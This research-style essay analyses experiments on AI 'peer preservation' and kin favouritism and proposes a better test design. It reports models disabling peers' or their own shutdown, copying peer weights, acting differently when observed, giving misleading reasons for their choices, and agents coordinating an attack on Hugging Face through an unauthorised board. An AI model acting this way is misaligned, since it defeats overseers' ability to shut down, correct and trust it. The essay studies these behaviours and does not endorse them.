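The researchers varied the history between the two agents by giving the critic a record of the agents' past work together, with a trust score out of ten. A friendly peer scored 9.5, a neutral one 5.2 and a hostile one 2.1. In some runs the critic came across this record in a company file. In others its instructions also mentioned the relationship, and in a third set it read a summary from its own memory.

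According to Kahn, who covered an earlier version with seven models, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a friendly peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are the highest rates, from particular models in particular scenarios, and are not typical of AI models in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

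Critics protected friendly peers more than hostile ones, but Potter and colleagues found that the critics also protected some peers they recognised as uncooperative. The critics protected themselves more when a peer was present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment, where mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Yang also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Of the four models, some overrode the shutdown, some refused on moral grounds and some complied fully.

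These results don't fit an agent that cares only about its running instance, since a peer's presence should make little difference to it. But they don't point to kinship either. Gemini 3 Flash noted in its reasoning that its own shutdown would leave the other agent without a partner. That reasoning is about a relationship, and similar reasoning is common in stories about human colleagues.

Supporting a kin-based explanation would require comparing peers of different ancestry. The replication describes conditions that varied the peer's history and how the critic learned of it, but none that varied whether the peer shared the critic's weights or developer. The high rates therefore can't show that models favour relatives.

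If models protected unrelated peers, that would count directly against the idea that they protect only their kin. Protection of hostile peers is less clear evidence, because a hostile peer can still be kin and Hamilton's rule does not require the recipient to be friendly. However, the critics' history with a peer had a large effect, which shows that they responded to something other than relatedness. If kinship were the main cause, a difficult past with the same relative should not have mattered so much.

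AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* wrongly places the study in the journal *Science*. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists it as a poster for its 2026 meeting. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, called it a working paper when it first appeared.

### People get the same protection

The replication's most useful experiment replaced the AI peer with a human employee. The history stayed the same, but a low score would now lead a company to fire the employee instead of shutting down an AI agent. *Peer preservation in LLMs* found no significant difference in how much critics protected people and AI agents across the four models tested.

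This result is strong evidence against a general loyalty among AI systems, because a person is about as unrelated to a model as a colleague can be. It fits a general aversion to harm, or imitation of stories in which people protect colleagues. The experiment did not test for a preference for exact copies, and it was too small to rule out a modest preference for AI peers. When the critic misbehaves about half the time, chance alone can easily produce a difference of nearly 20 percentage points in a single comparison of two sets of 50 runs.

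The replication confirmed that critics usually protect friendly peers more, but it did not reproduce some of the original rates. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the published ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different values from those it had published when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model or the service between runs. A rate of 99.7% therefore describes one service at one time and shouldn't be taken as a fixed trait of a lineage.

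In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models tended to be less protective, though the trend was uneven. If protection came from working out what would serve the lineage, we might expect larger models to be more protective, since they usually reason better. But the trend doesn't rule this out, because larger models may also be better at noticing a test or more thoroughly trained to follow instructions.

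Giving a model more time to reason had no consistent effect. It increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and produced no clear pattern in Kimi K3. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misconduct, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. But an agent can knowingly break a rule for many reasons, including sympathy for a colleague.

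Critics of the original study suspect that its staging shaped the results. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays a report by the news site Axios that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation, and quotes Potter's reply: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". Potter's position is reasonable, since a model that copies files because it is playing a part has still copied them. But it means that the researchers don't claim the models have the kind of goal that the lineage argument needs.

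A related criticism is that the wording of prompts may produce the behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research that found earlier cases of self-preservation depended largely on prompts stressing the importance of achieving a goal. Without that language, the rate fell almost to zero. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied a peer's weights when it ran in software that companies use to build real agents. This makes the result harder to attribute to unusual software, though the scenario was still invented.

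### Helping models with the same name

The more recent *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) varied which model received help. It tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings where they could comfort another AI agent, share resources with it or protect it from a distressing experiment. Each of the five models also took a turn as the recipient. Claude helped most often, in 38% of cases on average, while the others helped in 27% to 32%.

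Claude and Gemini treated their own model families better than other families, but Grok treated its own worse. Averaged across settings, a model's treatment of its own and other families differed by up to 13 percentage points. Claude's preference appeared in five of the seven settings, though in one of them it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. Gemini's preference came mainly from the two settings where Claude showed none.

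This pattern is hard to explain with a general theory of kin selection among AI systems, because Grok is harsher to its relatives, and Claude and Gemini favour theirs in different situations. We would expect such variety if each company's training and documents shaped its models' behaviour separately.

Cassel and colleagues then separated Claude's response to a peer's name from its response to the peer itself. In a setting where two agents needed the same resources, Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when it was labelled Opus 4.8. Claude shared with Opus 4.8 in 15% of cases when it was labelled GPT-5.5. Across the full comparison, the name clearly affected whether Claude shared, but the actual model had no significant effect, even though the two models behaved differently towards Claude.

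The experiment shows that Claude, in this setting, relied on the name and didn't detect its relatives from their behaviour. It doesn't show that Claude has no interest in its real relatives, because an agent that wanted to help its kin would also help an impostor if it believed the label. Similarly, a warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is acting on a habit that evolved because it feeds warbler chicks.

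Claude's explanations did not reliably reveal this preference. In 76% of sessions with a peer labelled as Claude, it justified sharing as "maximizing efficiency". When the peer had another label, it cited the need to focus on its own task in 87% of sessions. It also rated the abilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about equally, so the preference did not seem to come from expecting its namesake to use the resources better. Asking a model whether it favours its relatives is therefore not a sufficient test.

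Claude's behaviour also depended on factors unrelated to kinship that a general concern for others would take into account. As an experimenter testing 66 open-source models, none of them Claude models, it expressed more concern for larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern. It almost always helped a peer that expressed strong distress, but kept to its own task when the distress was mild or moderate. As a monitor of other agents' conversations, it intervened less often when intervening meant leaving more conversations unchecked.

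Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude to treat other AI systems according to the same core values that guide how it treats people. That instruction could help explain why Claude was generous overall, but it doesn't mention favouring other Claude models, so the preference for its own name needs another explanation. For instance, training that teaches a model to associate its own name with good character might lead it to trust anything with the same name.

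### Cooperation that looks like kinship

A model can also help similar models for entirely selfish reasons. Suppose two agents must each decide, at the same time, whether to pay 1 point to give the other 3. One agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability *X*, and will otherwise refuse to help. If the agent helps, it expects 3*X* − 1 points. If it refuses, the other agent will refuse too, so it expects 0. Helping is better whenever 3*X* > 1, or in general whenever

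*Xb > c*

This looks just like Hamilton's rule, with the probability of a matching choice in place of relatedness, but the agent counts only its own points. Philosophers dispute the reasoning because the agent's choice is only evidence of the other's choice, not a cause of it.

Many models seem to reason somewhat like this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of runs when the reported similarity was 80%, and it stopped cooperating above that. Each similarity level had only ten runs, so small differences mean little.

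The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the benefit to the group. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason as they did, rather than on whether it was the same model. Researchers who find only that similar models cooperate more could therefore mistake self-interest for kinship.

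Real incidents are even harder to interpret. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cassel and colleagues quote its finding that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some agents risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others.

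These agents helped systems like themselves even though it left them worse off, as we would expect from kin selection. But we can't tell whether relatedness mattered without comparing how much they helped related and unrelated agents. Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents might have regarded the whole group as one self. Other commentators attribute the agents' behaviour to altruism, a kind of advance commitment to cooperate, or training in groups.

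### A better test

A better test would measure what a model gives up for peers of different ancestry. Suppose a model has 100 units of computing time for a task, and each unit it uses improves its own score. Partway through, it learns that another agent will fail without more time. The instructions explicitly allow it to donate some of its own. This avoids a problem with the peer-preservation experiments, where an obedient model and an indifferent model would both let the shutdown go ahead.

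The experimenters would vary three things.

1. Ancestry. The peer has the same weights, is a fine-tuned variant of the same base model, or comes from another developer and has a different base.
2. History. The peer has been helpful to the model in the past or has obstructed it.
3. Identity. The model knows which system the peer is, or the experimenters hide this.

Together these make 12 combinations. The peer should be working for an unrelated customer and should never get a chance to help in return. It should also have no similar decision to make, so that the model can't treat its own generosity as evidence that the peer will be generous too.

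The table gives invented average donations, in units of computing time, for three simple explanations. The figures combine friendly and hostile histories to keep the table short.

| Explanation | Known copy | Known variant | Known outsider | Hidden copy | Hidden variant | Hidden outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin bias | 40 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Familiar style | 40 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
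| General harm-aversion | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A model with a kin bias would give more to closer relatives when it knew who they were, and would have to treat all peers alike when it didn't. A model that responds to familiar prose would keep favouring its relatives without being told who they were, because they would still write in a similar way. A model that only dislikes harm would help whoever needed it.

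A recipient's history would probably affect donations under all three explanations, since even a biased agent may give less to a recipient that has obstructed it. Kin bias predicts that a copy will receive more than an outsider with the same history, but not that a hostile copy will receive more than a friendly outsider, as people often prefer a good friend to a difficult cousin.

An agent that regarded all its copies as itself would produce a different pattern. It might give 40 units to an exact copy and only 10 to a variant or an outsider, because it would regard a variant as a different agent.

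Experimenters would need to distinguish kin bias from a preference for familiar style, because a model might recognise its relatives from their writing even when the experimenters hide names. They could have a model from another lineage imitate the first model's style, and tell the first model that the imitator is unrelated. The first model would then donate little if it favoured kin and a lot if it favoured familiar style. Experimenters would also need to replace the peer with a human to see whether the help extends beyond AI.

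Brand loyalty could also be mistaken for a goal about lineage, because models from one developer usually share a name as well as ancestors. Open-weights models make it possible to tell the two apart, because one company can fine-tune another company's model and sell it under a new name. A developer can also train a new model from scratch under an old name. A model that favours its lineage and knows these facts should prefer the renamed relative, while one that favours its brand should prefer its namesake.

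The experimenters could distinguish a goal from a habit by letting the model discover that a label is false. Suppose a peer has the model's own name, but a reliable record shows that it came from another developer. A model that helps anything called Claude out of habit might continue to help this peer, but a model with a lineage goal should stop favouring it. A model with that goal might even use some of its computing time to check a peer's ancestry before deciding how much to donate. Cassel and colleagues' comparison of names and models would be a good starting point, because they have shown that the name alone can change what Claude does.

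The type of benefit also matters, because comforting a distressed copy does nothing to increase the number of copies. It would be weak evidence of a lineage goal even if the model comforted only its relatives. Experimenters could let the model choose between making a copy's current task easier and improving that copy's chance of further deployment. A model that cared about its copies' welfare might make the task easier, while one that wanted its lineage to spread should choose deployment. For safety, the deployment could take place in a closed test environment.

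Such a test would need more runs than most existing tests. If a model donates to outsiders in 30% of runs and to copies in 40%, researchers need about 350 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twelve conditions would take about 4,200 runs per model. Researchers should also use many different tasks, because the preferences Cassel and colleagues found varied so much between settings.

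Hiding identities also has a practical use. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing models' names from the material that supervising models read, to stop a supervisor from favouring its own kind. This should help if the bias depends on names, as Claude's apparently did. It would do less against a bias towards familiar writing, and would not change the effect of a friendly history between models unless the designers hid that history too.

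### Where a kin bias could come from

If a model passed every part of this test and reliably gave up more to help closer relatives, we still wouldn't know why. Its developer might have rewarded teams of identical instances for their joint score, or trained it on text that praised loyalty to one's successors. It might also have learned from human writing that family comes first, and treated other copies as family. Any of these could explain the behaviour even if related models had never left more copies by helping one another.

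To show that selection was responsible for the model's bias towards its relatives, researchers would need evidence that earlier systems differed in how strongly they favoured their relatives and passed this bias to their descendants. They would also need evidence that systems with a stronger bias left more copies because relatives helped one another. If those systems spread because they were better at coding, the bias merely accompanied a useful trait.

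Testing a model at several stages of training would help to find where a bias began. The replication did this for peer preservation with OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The total rate of misconduct across the four kinds was 16.3 after the first stage of instruction training, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 in the final version. But copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving differently under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Later training seems to have changed how this model protected its peers more than how often it did so.

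If a kin bias appeared partway through one such training run, competition between lineages could not have produced it, because only one model was changing. Selection could still make the bias more common later if models with it caused more copies to be made of relatives that shared it.
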